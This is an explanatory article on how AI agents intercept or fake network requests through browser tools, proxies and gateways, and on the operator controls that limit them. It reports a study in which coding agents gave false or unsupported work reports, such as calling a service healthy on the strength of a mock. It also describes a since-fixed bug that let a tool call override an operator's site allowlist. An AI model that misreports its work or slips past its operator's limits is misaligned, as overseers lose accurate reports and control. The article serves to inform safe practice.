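# AI agents that intercept or fake network requests on live systems: when it is legitimate and when to ask first

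## Where a request can be intercepted, and whom it affects

Network interception means placing software between a program and the network to read, change, block or answer the program's requests. Web developers do it every day. For example, to see how a shop's page behaves when the payment service is down, a developer can add a rule in her own browser that makes the payment request fail, then remove it afterward. The real payment service keeps running throughout. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating software) can do the same through the browsers and developer tools they run. This is ordinary work on a copy of the shop used only for testing, but on the shop that real customers use, the same rule can lose an order or cut off a service for everyone. How far the damage reaches depends largely on where the rule sits in the request's path and what it does with the requests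 it catches.

### One order, from the page to the server and back

Take a shop at the invented address shop.example. A customer opens the page, puts a kettle in the basket and presses "Place order".

The browser and the shop communicate over HTTP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, from Mozilla's reference site for web developers, explains that a client, usually a browser, sends a request and a server returns a response. Just opening the page takes many requests. The browser fetches an HTML document, then the scripts, style sheets and images the document lists, and the scripts may fetch more data.

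Before the first request can leave, the browser needs a numeric address for the host, which is the name of the machine or service it has to reach (here, shop.example). Name servers supply that number. As MDN's *How the web works* explains, they match a web address to an IP address such as 192.0.2.172. The browser then opens a connection and sends its message. Pressing the order button produces something like this:

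```
POST /api/orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
Cookie: session=8f3a

{"item": "kettle", "quantity": 1}
```

The first word is the method, which specifies the kind of operation. The path follows it, and the path and host together make up most of the request's address, or URL. The lines below are headers, which carry extra information for the server. One of them here is a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. HTTP doesn't link one request to the next, so the server uses the cookie to match this order to the customer's basket. The body follows the blank line and contains the data.

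The server records the order and returns a response with a status code, headers and a body. A code of 200 means success, 201 means the server created something, and 500 and 503 report failures on the server's side. A script in the page reads the code and shows either a thank-you message or an error. The script normally has no other evidence of what happened. If other software supplies a 201 and a plausible body, the customer sees the thank-you message even if the server never recorded the order.

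A request's HTTP method is a first hint of how much is at stake. According to MDN's *A typical HTTP session*, GET requests "should only retrieve data", while POST sends data to a server so that it may change its state. A request that changes something on the server, such as placing an order or saving a setting, is a write. Using GET only to retrieve data is a convention, though, and a badly built site can change its records in response to a GET.

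### What interception can do to a request

There are four basic operations, and they differ in what reaches the real server.

| Operation | What the intercepting software does | Does the real server receive the request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Records the request and the response, and alters neither | Yes, unchanged |
| Abort | Makes the request fail before it leaves | No |
| Mock | Gives the program an invented response in place of the server's | No |
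| Rewrite, then forward | Changes the address, method, headers or body and sends on the result | Yes, in altered form, unless the new address belongs to a different server |

*Network*, a page in the manual for the browser automation library Playwright, describes three commands for handling an intercepted request. One sends the request on, with changes if the developer wants them, one answers it without using the network, and one makes it fail. A route is a rule that applies one of these commands to every request whose address matches a pattern. Two asterisks in a pattern match any characters, including slashes, so `**/api/orders` matches that path on any host. If a developer writes this route for a test copy of an online shop, it will still apply if the same browser session moves on to the real shop.

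The table is accurate for the simple cases, but the tools also allow mixtures. Playwright can send the request to the real server, edit the response, and pass the edited version to the page. Its manual lists this under "Mock APIs", next to mocks that never contact the server. Whether the request reaches the server hardly matters for a GET that fetches a page title, but it determines whether an order for the kettle exists.

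The effect of an interception also depends on its timing. *Fetch Domain*, the Chrome DevTools reference for Chrome's own interception commands, describes rules that can pause traffic either before the browser sends the request, which is the default, or after the server's response has begun to arrive. The command that makes a request fail works at both stages, but it only keeps the request from reaching the server at the first. If an agent uses it on an order at the second stage, the server has already received the order and probably recorded it, so the page reports an error even though the purchase probably went through.

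Rewriting a request can turn a read into a write. One example in Playwright's manual uses a single line to resend every request from a page as a POST. It illustrates the syntax, but on a site with real data nobody could be sure what those POSTs would do. They would also go out under the customer's login, because Playwright ignores any replacement cookie and the browser attaches its stored cookie instead.

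Observing leaves the server's data alone. It does expose whatever the bodies contain, which on a live shop includes names and addresses.

### Where the rule sits

The narrowest place to intercept a request is inside one browser session. Playwright's routes sit between the page and the browser's network code, and they cover either one page or one browser context, an isolated session with its own cookies. This session-level interception changes what one person or agent sees, and other visitors' traffic never passes through it. It is easy to undo by removing the route, closing the session or, in Chrome, issuing one command that switches interception off. The page may still show fake data until it makes a fresh request. In an example from Playwright's *Network & Mocking*, a mocked 503 makes a page show "Something went wrong" with a retry button. After the mock is removed, clicking the button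 loads the real list of users.

Session-level rules can also miss requests. Some sites install a service worker, a script that handles the site's requests inside the browser, and Playwright's routes may not catch requests that go through it. Playwright's advice is to block service workers when network events seem to be missing. An agent that skipped this step could set a rule to abort all order requests and still place an order.

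Requests can be intercepted more widely by a proxy on one machine, a separate program that other programs' traffic passes through. *Proxy Modes*, from the documentation for mitmproxy, a common debugging proxy, explains how it can capture everything on the computer, only programs with a given name, or a single process. In this "local capture" mode, the captured program gets no indication that a proxy is there. Using it on a laptop affects whoever uses the laptop. On a machine that runs the shop's server, the same setting would capture the server's outgoing requests, such as calls to a card-payment company, which concern every customer.

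Undoing a local proxy takes more steps than removing a route. In the default mode, someone first has to direct traffic to the proxy, and mitmproxy's *Getting Started* notes that this setting may be in the operating system, the browser or an environment variable. If the proxy stops but the setting stays, programs keep sending requests to a port where nothing is listening, and the requests fail. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, prevents an ordinary proxy from reading or altering traffic. mitmproxy gets around this by acting as its own certificate authority. It generates a certificate for shop.example on the spot, and the browser accepts it because the user has already told the machine to trust mitmproxy. That trust also remains after the debugging session until someone removes it.

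Another leftover can be an edited hosts file, a list on the computer that overrides the name servers. mitmproxy's manual suggests editing it so that a site's public name points to the developer's own machine. The address bar then shows the public name, but the page comes from a private copy of the site.

Interception affects the most people at points that carry many people's traffic, and a rule there is shared interception. Large sites rarely connect visitors directly to the server that processes their requests. A gateway, or reverse proxy, receives requests on the servers' behalf and passes them on. A content delivery network (CDN) does much the same from many locations and keeps copies of pages close to visitors. A service mesh is a layer of proxies that handles traffic between a company's own services. In 2022, the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, described reverse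 proxies and CDNs as part of the critical infrastructure of many websites.

The same fake response can affect one person or every customer, depending on where the request is intercepted. Suppose someone mocks an online shop's order request with a 201 response, which normally means the order was created. If they do this in one browser, that user sees a thank-you page for an order that doesn't exist, while other customers can still place orders. If they do it at the gateway, every customer sees the thank-you page and the shop receives no orders.

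AWS's *Mock integrations for REST APIs in API Gateway* presents gateway mocks as a way for one team to start building against another team's service before that service is finished. The gateway generates the response itself and needs no server behind it. AWS's sample returns a 200 with the message "Go ahead without me." This is a good use of a mock because there is no working service yet to cut off.

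A service mesh offers the full range of operations. The widely used Istio intercepts a company's network traffic with proxies and reprograms them whenever an operator changes the rules. *Virtual Service*, Istio's reference page for routing rules, describes a type of rule that can return a fixed 503, abort a share of requests with an error code (1 in 1,000 in the example), rewrite requests before forwarding them, or mirror them. Mirroring sends a copy of each request to a second server while the first handles the original. Because the second server also receives the request, a mirrored order writes to whatever database that server uses, even though mirroring resembles observation.

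The reach of an Istio rule depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the rule doesn't specify which gateways it applies to, it applies to every sidecar in the mesh (the proxy that runs next to each service). If an abort doesn't specify a percentage, it affects no requests. A rule can also be very narrow, as in one example that matches only requests whose "end-user" header has the value "jason". Shared interception therefore need not change everyone's responses, but everyone's requests still pass through it, so a mistake in the matching condition can extend the rule to requests it wasn't meant to affect.

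An operator can undo a gateway or mesh rule by restoring the earlier configuration. Later requests then behave normally, but orders that the gateway never forwarded are not recovered. CDNs and name servers are slower to recover because both involve stored copies. A CDN or a visitor's browser may keep a bad response after the rule that produced it is removed. A changed name-server record sends visitors to a different machine, and computers that cached the record keep going there after it is corrected, until the cached copy expires.

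Session-level interception is safe for other people's incoming traffic, but the session can still send writes to the real server. If a mock gives a settings page an invented list of users and someone then presses "Save", the page may send that list to the server in a request that no route catches. The change then affects everyone who relies on those settings.

### Development, staging and production

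Whether such a write matters depends on what receives it. Software teams usually run several copies of the same service. A development server is a copy for building and testing, often on the developer's own computer, and no outside user depends on it. Staging is a rehearsal copy that resembles the live service but doesn't serve real users. A production host is a machine or address that serves real users or holds real data. A copy's connections don't always match its label. Test code sometimes writes to the production database, for example, so a host's name may not be enough to classify it.

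### How an agent makes the change

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time. With tools, the user no longer has to carry out each step. The program that runs the model supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. To call a tool, the model writes its name and inputs in a fixed format. The surrounding software then performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step.

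The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. It lets a model discover tools and call them without a person starting each call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. It does not require any particular way of involving the user, so whether anyone sees a confirmation prompt depends on the application.

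An agent can set up a mock with a single call. In Playwright's version for agents, the call requires only an address pattern; a status code, a body and header changes are optional. No field records whether the host is a development or production server.

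## What agents' browser tools allow

Playwright's tools for agents and agent-browser, a command-line program that agents use to control a browser, both have commands that fake or block requests. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents has no such command, but an agent can get much the same result by running a script in the page. By default, all three let an agent read a session's traffic.

### One call in Playwright

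Playwright's MCP server, the program that offers its tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, always lets an agent read network requests. To mock requests or take the browser offline, the agent needs the "network" capability, which is off until someone adds `--caps=network` to the server's start-up settings. This default protects people who only want an agent to look at pages, but whoever adds the setting turns the capability on for every site the agent visits later.

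With the capability on, the agent can call `browser_route` with an address pattern. If the pattern is `**/api/orders` and the agent then presses "Place order" for the kettle, the result depends on which optional fields it filled in when it called `browser_route`.

| Fields besides the pattern | What the page receives | What the shop's server receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `status: 503` | A 503 error | Nothing |
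| `body` only | The invented body, with status 200 | Nothing |
| `headers` or `removeHeaders` only | The server's real response | The order, with those headers added or removed |
| None | The server's real response | The order, unchanged |

According to the manual for Playwright's command-line version, a route "either fulfills or rewrites" a request. If the route sets a status or a body, Playwright returns a mock response. Otherwise, the request goes on to the real server. Under that rule, if an agent tries to fake an order but sets only the content type, the shop receives a real order.

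The tool has no abort option, so Playwright's examples block requests by returning a 404 for images and a 204 (success with no content) for analytics. Missing images are easy to spot, but the 204 is harder to notice because the page's script gets the same signal it would get if the analytics server had accepted the data.

Another example strips the cookie and authorization headers from requests, so the server should treat the visitor as signed out. Playwright's library ignores replacement cookies, so it would be sensible to check that removing one worked, using the request log, which can show the headers of any single request. An agent that wrongly believed it was signed out might press buttons it would otherwise leave alone.

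To add a delay or make the answer depend on the request, the agent can pass JavaScript to a tool named `browser_run_code_unsafe`. A similar sample for the command-line version reads the body of each request, then returns read, write and delete permissions if the role is "admin" and read-only permission otherwise. Code like this can call the Playwright library's own commands, including those that abort a request or edit a real response, so the table covers only the simple tool.

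`browser_route_list` prints the pattern and fake response for each of the agent's active routes. `browser_unroute` removes one pattern, or every route if the agent gives no pattern. The list is worth checking whenever the agent reads the request log, because log entries in Playwright's samples, such as `[POST] https://api.example.com/users/create => [201] Created`, don't show where the response came from. An agent that set a mock early in a long task could later read the log and mistake fake orders for real ones.

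In offline mode, one call makes every request in the browser fail until another call restores the connection. Because this affects all requests, there is no address pattern to get wrong. Playwright's example uses offline mode to check that an app shows a "No internet connection" message.

### Routes and approvals in agent-browser

agent-browser has separate options for the two operations. `network route` with an address and `--abort` blocks matching requests, and with `--body` it answers them with a mock. Routes act before the browser sends the request, so an aborted order never reaches the shop. The agent can limit a route to one type of resource, such as scripts, and `network unroute` removes one route or all of them.

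A page on `www.example.com` often calls an API on `api.example.com`, which is a different origin (the combination of scheme, host and port). Browsers restrict calls between origins, so a mock for such a call produces a network error unless the agent names the page's origin with `--allow-origin`. An agent that omits this flag could wrongly report the error as a fault in the site.

According to agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026), tabs that open from a click on a page have also inherited the session's routes since version 0.37.0, released in September 2026. This keeps a mock working during tests when a link opens a new tab, but it's another way for a route set up on the test copy to stay active on the real shop.

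agent-browser's *Security* states that by default the program "imposes no restrictions on navigation, actions, or output", so an agent can intercept or fake requests without anyone's approval. The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) can add an action policy, a file that lists which categories of action to allow or deny. A background process checks each command against the file and immediately rejects any that are forbidden.

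The categories are broad. "Network" covers setting and removing routes, reading the request log, and recording traffic to a file. Denying the category to prevent mocks also takes away the log the agent needs to find out why a page is failing, while allowing it for debugging also lets the agent fake orders. Recording carries risk too, because the files include cookies and POST data. The category also applies to every host. To permit mocks on the test copy but forbid them on the live shop, an operator would need separate sessions with separate policies, and some way to keep each session on its own host.

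To prevent mocks, a policy has to deny "eval" as well as "network", because "eval" covers running scripts in the page, and a script can replace the function the page uses to send requests. Of the two sample policies in agent-browser's manual, the permissive one denies "eval" but allows "network". The restrictive one allows only six categories, which include neither "eval" nor "network". Clicking is one of the six, so an agent under that policy could still place a real order, although it couldn't fake one.

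The operator can also require confirmation for a category of commands instead of denying it. A command in that category then pauses and returns an identification code, and someone approves or denies it with a second command. If nobody answers within 60 seconds, agent-browser denies the action. In an interactive setting, agent-browser prints "Allow? [y/N]" in the terminal and denies the action if no terminal is attached. Denying unanswered requests is the right default for an agent that works overnight.

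The confirmation feature still has two weaknesses. In non-interactive mode, `confirm` is a command like any other, so the software that runs the agent has to make sure that a person issues it, not the agent. Requiring confirmation for the whole "network" category also produces a prompt every time the agent reads the log. Experiments on approval are relevant to whether people still read prompts when most of them are about harmless actions.

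Older versions of agent-browser sometimes failed to enforce the operator's policy. According to its source code, version 0.19.0 ignored a policy file it couldn't read and ran as if there were none. Version 0.39.2, released on 22 October 2026, denies actions in that case. Before version 0.41.0, released six days later, a tool call could replace the operator's list of permitted sites by hiding its own `--allowed-domains` setting in an ordinary argument, such as the name of a page element. A team running an old version may therefore have less protection than the current manual describes.

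### Approval for each write

On 9 November 2026, agent-browser added an experimental feature called saved flows, which has much finer controls. The agent does a browser task once while the program records the requests behind it. Later runs send those requests directly and use the page only if that fails. In the manual's example, the agent records a search for a kettle and then repeats it for a toaster.

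Repeating a write, such as an order, can do harm that repeating a search does not, so when an agent saves a flow, agent-browser lists every write in it with an identifier, a method and an address. It counts a request as a write unless the method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS, or the request is a query in GraphQL, a query language that often sends reads by POST. It also marks some GET requests as "suspected" writes if part of the path is a word such as "delete", "unsubscribe" or "logout". Some badly built sites change records in response to a GET, and this check catches those requests only if the path contains such a word. A GET to `/cart/add` would still be counted as a read.

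A run pauses before each unapproved write and prompts for confirmation, which covers only that write. The user can approve writes in advance by listing their identifiers, but the operator can still require a prompt for a particular write or forbid it. If a new value would turn a recorded read into a write that isn't on the list, the run blocks the request.

It is better to ask a person to approve one operation at one address than to ask "may the agent use the network?" A separate setting approves all of a flow's writes at once, but people who use it routinely lose most of the benefit of these narrower questions.

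If the connection drops after the program sends the order for the kettle but before a reply arrives, the shop may or may not have recorded the order. Sending it again might buy a second kettle. A saved flow therefore ends with the code `outcome_unknown` and never resends the write, and agent-browser's manual instructs the agent to check the site before running the flow again. The run ends the same way if the server returns a 500-range error, or a redirect or login page where the flow expected data. If the server plainly rejects the request, such as with a 400, the program treats the write as not applied and may try another way of sending it.

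Ordinary commands got a similar rule only in October 2026. Before version 0.39.1, agent-browser could run a command twice if the response from its background process was lost.

The per-write approvals apply only to saved flows. When an agent opens the shop in an ordinary session and clicks "Place order", the click is subject only to whatever controls the operator has set for all clicks. Direct requests from saved flows also go through a check of whether the address is local or public, which can help distinguish a development server from a production host.

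### Chrome's tools and issue 848

Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* lists two network tools, both read-only. One lists requests, and the other fetches the details of a single request. The emulation tool comes closest to rewriting requests, since it can add custom headers such as login tokens. Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 149)* (2026) announced this feature in June, when Google declared the server stable.

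Even without a mock command, an agent can fake a response by running JavaScript in the page, which is allowed by default according to the settings reference from Chrome for Developers. A script can replace the page's request function with one that returns an invented answer, and the page's code then behaves as if the server had replied. This method is cruder than a route because it misses requests that don't go through that function, such as an ordinary form submission. An operator can turn off script execution with one setting, but has to know to do it.

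By default, the Chrome DevTools MCP server starts its own copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so the agent doesn't begin with the user's logins. It can also connect to the browser a person is already using. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) gives the example of debugging a page behind a sign-in. The user must first enable remote debugging, which is off by default. Chrome then shows a permission dialog every time the server requests a debugging session, and displays a banner throughout the session.

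That dialog covers only the connection, not what the agent does afterward. Google notes that once the user clicks "Allow", the server has access to every open window of the profile. A developer who meant to share a test page may also have shared the live shop's admin page in another window. Connecting through an open debugging port is riskier. Google warns that any application on the machine can use the port to control the browser, and advises against visiting sensitive sites while it is open.

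Some developers want Chrome's server to intercept requests as well. In the project's GitHub issue 848, *Network Request Interception and URL Replacement*, marco-prontera asked for tools that would let an agent redirect requests and replace responses, in order to test development versions of scripts on production pages. The agent would replace a script that the live page loads with the new version, reload the page and measure the difference before release.

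Chrome for Developers' *Network panel improvements* describes how developers can already override the content of a response by hand in Chrome's debugging panel, for instance to mock an API that isn't ready. marco-prontera objected that this manual work can't become part of an automated test.

Testing a new script on a live site is a good reason to intercept requests on a production host. Only the test browser gets the new script, so this is much safer than releasing it to every visitor. But the login and the server are real. On a shop's site, for example, a bug in the code that saves orders can put a bad order in the shop's actual records. A flat ban on interception at production hosts would rule out this kind of test, but under blanket permission nobody would have to check whether the script can write to real records.

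Google doesn't appear to have added the feature. In January 2026 the issue had no assignee and no linked code change. Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 151)* (July 2026) and *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 152)* (August 2026) announce mainly memory-debugging tools for agents. The settings reference as of November has no option for mocks.

It does let whoever starts the server block addresses that match given patterns. This is interception too, but the operator, not the agent, controls it.

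### Blocking requests to contain an agent

Many of the limits that operators put on agents work by intercepting requests. skills.sh's *Safe Browser* (2026), a set of instructions for building a demonstration agent, describes an agent with a single browser tool, which intercepts every request and aborts any whose host isn't on an allowlist (a list of approved hosts). A developer might abort requests in the same way to test an error message. If instructions on a malicious page lead the agent to try to send private data to a site that isn't on the list, the tool blocks the request before it is sent.

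How well an allowlist restricts an agent depends on the tool. Playwright accepts lists of allowed and blocked origins, but its documentation describes them as "convenience guardrails, not a security boundary", because they don't affect redirects, which send the browser to a different address. Even if an operator allowed only the test copy of the shop, that copy could redirect the agent to the real one.

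agent-browser's allowlist is stricter. It is meant to stop redirects to other sites, it covers page loads and the resources inside them, and the agent can't drop it in the middle of a session. Some kinds of connection are harder to block, and a script in the page could in theory undo part of the protection. The manual therefore recommends denying "eval" and adding network controls outside the browser.

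Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist* reports that the allowlist option requires Chrome 149 and didn't work with a browser that identified itself as Chrome 145. The page tools worked once the writer removed the option, but this also removed the protection. It was still possible to check the agent's destinations afterward, but the article points out that doing so can't stop a request that has already been sent.

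Even a strict allowlist may not separate a test copy from the live service. agent-browser's recommended configuration for production use allows `your-app.com` and `*.your-app.com`. If a team keeps its test copy at `staging.your-app.com`, that list allows both the copy and the live site. Removing the first entry wouldn't help, because the wildcard also matches the bare domain. An allowlist also doesn't distinguish reads from writes, so an agent allowed to browse a shop's site can also place orders there.

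agent-browser also rejects the allowlist when the agent attaches to a browser that is already running or uses an existing Chrome profile, because pages may have run before the program could contain them. A user might want the allowlist most in those sessions, since they are the most likely to hold the user's logins. To have both a login and the allowlist, the user has to sign in again in a fresh session.

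Manuals and changelogs are good evidence of what an agent can do and how it behaves by default. They don't show how many operators turn on confirmation or how often agents set routes on live sites. For example, one changelog entry records a bug that could run a command twice, but not whether anyone's order went through twice.

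## How a change in one browser can damage live data

Intercepting or faking requests in one browser session can damage data that everyone uses. The request sequences below are hypothetical, derived from the rules of HTTP and the browser tools' manuals rather than from incident reports, so they don't show how often such damage happens.

### Saving invented settings

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent how the settings page looks for a shop that delivers to only one country. The agent fakes the response to the request that loads the settings, so the page fills its form with invented values. To test the layout, the agent ticks "Offer gift wrap" and presses "Save".

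```
GET /api/settings?view=form
    the mock answers:  {"countries": ["Testland"],
                        "orders_email": "test@example.com",
                        "gift_wrap": false}

PUT /api/settings      {"countries": ["Testland"],
                        "orders_email": "test@example.com",
                        "gift_wrap": true}
    the real server answers:  200
```

The agent ticked only one box, but the real shop now delivers only to Testland and emails its order notices to an address nobody reads.

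*PUT*, a section of the HTTP standard RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines the method as a request to create or replace a resource's state with the state in the request. As http.dev explains, a page that uses PUT to update one field therefore has to send the full record, while the PATCH method sends only the changes. With PATCH, the agent would still have turned on gift wrap for the real shop, but it would not have changed the list of countries.

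The address determines whether the save gets past the mock. Playwright's simple mock tool matches addresses and has no field for the HTTP method, so if a page loads and saves its settings at the same address, the mock intercepts the save too and the server receives nothing. In the sequence above, only the load's address ends in `?view=form`. Playwright's patterns have to match the entire address, so a rule written for the load doesn't match the save, which reaches the server.

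The write also reaches the server if the agent removes its route before pressing "Save", because the form still contains the invented values. After removing its mocks, an agent has to reload the page before doing anything else on it.

Some services prevent accidental overwrites with an ETag, a label for one version of a record. The page returns the label when it saves, and the server refuses the save if the record has changed since the page loaded it. This catches two people editing at once, but not invented data. Playwright's sample code for editing a real response keeps the original headers, including any ETag. An agent that uses it can therefore give the page false values with a current ETag, and the server accepts the save as an ordinary edit. A wholly invented response would probably lack the label, and a strict server would reject the save.

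The wrong settings can spread quickly. Under RFC 9110, a cache that passes on a successful PUT discards its stored copies of the record, so the next visitor gets the new version. Recovery depends on whether someone kept the old values. The standard uses the example of an article with a separate address for each version, where a PUT to the current version may also add an entry to the article's history. If the settings have a similar history, the owner can restore them in a minute. Otherwise, the old list of countries may exist only in a backup.

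### Charging a customer twice

Suppose the agent is testing what the checkout page does when a payment fails. It writes a rule that sends the payment request to the server, discards the reply and gives the page a 503 error.

```
POST /api/payments     {"order": 1187, "amount": 40}
    the real server charges the card and answers:  201
    the page receives:  503

POST /api/payments     {"order": 1187, "amount": 40}     (retry)
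    the real server charges the card again and answers:  201
```

An ordinary mocked 503 can't cause this, because the first request never leaves the browser. A rule that discards a real reply is still useful, because real networks lose replies, and a lost reply is a harder test for a checkout page than a request that never arrives. But the test should run on a copy of the shop that can't charge real cards.

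The table shows the total number of charges if the rule affects only the first attempt.

| What happens to the first attempt | Charges before the retry | Charges after the retry | Charges after the retry, if both attempts carry the same idempotency key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abort before sending | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mocked 503 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real response replaced by a 503 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the rule stays in place, each further retry adds a charge, and the page keeps showing an error.

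*Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016) separates retries that a user starts, for example by pressing a button twice, from those that software sends on its own. Either kind would charge the customer again here. An agent testing error handling is quite likely to press "Retry", since that button is part of the test.

A request is idempotent if repeating it has the same intended effect on the server as sending it once. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, PUT, DELETE and the methods that only read data are idempotent, but HTTP doesn't guarantee this for POST and PATCH. Idempotent requests can still do damage. The PUT that overwrote the shop's settings is idempotent, so pressing "Save" three times does no more harm than pressing it once, but the first press replaces the whole record.

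Under RFC 9110, as ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* summarizes it, client software shouldn't automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it knows that doing so is safe or can tell that the server never applied the original. Proxies must not automatically repeat such requests. Nottingham argued that web applications can't rely on this rule, because some sites require browsers to retry POSTs, and that applications have to detect duplicates themselves. His draft had a placeholder instead of references for the claim about POSTs, but the advice to detect duplicates is sound even if such sites are rare.

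The usual way to detect repeated requests is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to an operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how version 1 of the payment company's API handles these keys. Stripe saves the status code and body of the first response for each key, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the saved response without performing the operation again. If both attempts in the example carried the same key, the retry would get the original 201, because the fake 503 existed only in the agent's browser.

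This works only if both attempts carry the same key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* suggests using a random value or deriving the key from something like the ID of the shopping cart. If the page generates a new random key each time someone presses the button, pressing it twice creates two payments. If the key is based on the cart, Stripe treats the second press as a repeat of the first. The shop's own server can also undo the protection by making a new key for every POST it receives from a browser. Stripe then gets two different keys and treats the second charge as a new one.

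Services also differ in how they treat idempotency keys. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and replays stored responses, including 500 errors. Cash App's payment API keeps results for at least 30 days, but only for successes and permanent client errors. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2023), a draft with an expiry date of May 2024, proposed a standard header for keys on POST and PATCH requests. An agent can't assume that an unfamiliar checkout has any such protection.

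Stripe advises developers to treat a payment that returns a 500 as indeterminate and to look up what happened before retrying with a new key. This is good advice for any agent that gets an error on a live checkout, even one that doesn't remember setting a route.

### Sending altered headers to the wrong host

Playwright's manual for agents has an example that adds the header `X-Debug: 1` to every request matching `**/api/**`. An agent might do this on a test copy of the shop to make its requests easy to find in the logs. But the pattern doesn't name a host, so it also matches requests to the live shop and to other companies.

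```
GET  https://test.shop.example/api/basket    X-Debug: 1    intended
POST https://shop.example/api/orders         X-Debug: 1    live shop
POST https://pay.example/api/cards           X-Debug: 1    payment company
```

Most servers will probably ignore a header they don't recognize. But a server that recognizes `X-Debug` might log whole requests, including customers' addresses, or put internal details in its error messages.

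A login token in a header is a bigger concern. Playwright applies added headers, except cookies, to every step of a redirect. If an agent adds a token for the test copy and the test copy redirects to another company's site, that company receives the token. Naming the host in the pattern, as in `https://test.shop.example/api/**`, stops the rule from applying to the other two hosts in the example. It doesn't stop the token from being sent on a redirect, because Playwright checks the pattern only against the original request.

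Changing a header can even stop an idempotency key from preventing duplicates. Cash App recognizes a repeated key only within one region, which the client specifies in a header named `X-Region`. In an example from its documentation, a client creates a payment with the region set to PDX and retries with it set to IAD, and Cash App creates two payments. A route that changed this header between attempts, or removed the key, would also produce two payments.

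Removing headers can leave an agent partly signed in. The browser attaches cookies after Playwright's rule has run, so a rule that strips both `cookie` and `authorization` may remove only the authorization header. Some servers would harmlessly reject the request, but a shop that allows guest checkout might accept an order without linking it to the customer's account. The agent may not be able to confirm which headers it sent, because Playwright doesn't reliably list browser-attached headers while a route is active. A better check is to see whether the agent can open a page that requires a login.

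The Referer header identifies the page a request came from. Some sites check it to block cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110) warns that intermediaries that strip this header indiscriminately interfere with that protection. An agent that removed the header from all requests to reduce tracking could cause the same problem in its own session.

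### Blocking a request that did necessary work

Pages send many requests that have no visible result. An agent might abort them to make a page load faster or to reduce clutter in the request log. On a live shop, some of them could be these:

```
POST https://fraud.example/check          aborted
POST https://shop.example/api/consent     aborted    {"marketing": false}
POST https://shop.example/api/audit       aborted    {"viewed": "customer 52"}
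POST https://shop.example/api/orders      the real server answers:  201
```

The order goes through without its fraud check, so the shop may hold it for review or accept a payment it should have refused. The customer declined marketing emails, but the shop has no record of that. The audit request would have logged that someone using this login opened a customer's details, so an investigator won't find the visit in the log. Removing the route doesn't restore these records.

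Aborting read requests can also leave gaps in the server's records. Java Code Geeks' *HTTP methods* notes that a GET may create log or audit entries on the server. If the server logs each time someone opens a customer's file, blocking the GET also prevents the entry. The log is still accurate if the page never receives the file. But if the agent fills the page from a saved copy, someone has looked at the customer's details and the log doesn't show it.

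Blocking analytics requests can help keep a shop's data accurate. If an agent opens a small shop's checkout 200 times in a night and never buys anything, it makes the shop's sales figures look worse than they are. Both Playwright and agent-browser use `**/analytics/**` as an example of a pattern to block. But a request with "analytics" in its address may do more than count visits. A site could record consent at `/analytics/consent`, and the pattern would block that too, so it's worth reading a few of the requests in the log before blocking them.

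Blocking requests by type is riskier. One agent-browser example blocks every script to see how a page works without them, then opens a local development server. On a live checkout, the same command would also block the fraud check and the consent banner if the site runs them as scripts.

### Mistaking a mock for the live service

A mock that an agent forgets to remove can do harm without changing any records. For example, an agent might mock the order request in the morning to test the thank-you page, and still have the mock active that afternoon when the user asks it to check the live checkout in the same session.

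```
10:00   the agent sets a route:  **/api/orders  ->  201
15:00   POST https://shop.example/api/orders
            the mock answers:  201
15:01   the agent reports:  "Checkout is working."
```

If an agent forgets to remove a fake success response, it may report that checkout works while the real checkout is down, which gives the owner a reason not to look. A forgotten fake 503 leads the agent to report an outage that isn't happening, and someone may then restart a healthy server or undo a good release, which does affect customers. Opening the link in a new tab doesn't remove the fake response if the route applies to the whole browser session.

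There is some evidence that agents draw false conclusions from mocks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version that was still running.

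The researchers checked 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). This includes errors as minor as a wrong count of to-do items, so it isn't the rate at which agents misreport whether a service works. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 56 treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. That set contains only claims that users noticed and challenged, so the share among all false claims could be quite different. None of the cases the paper describes involves a forgotten browser route. The closest is the plugin case, where the agent had just run the mock test itself. A route set five hours earlier would be easier to overlook.

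Correcting a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The researchers built a detector that compares an agent's claims with its records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they just asked the same model to look for them. The call that sets a route would normally be in those records, so a detector like this might catch a report based on a mock, but the researchers didn't test that.

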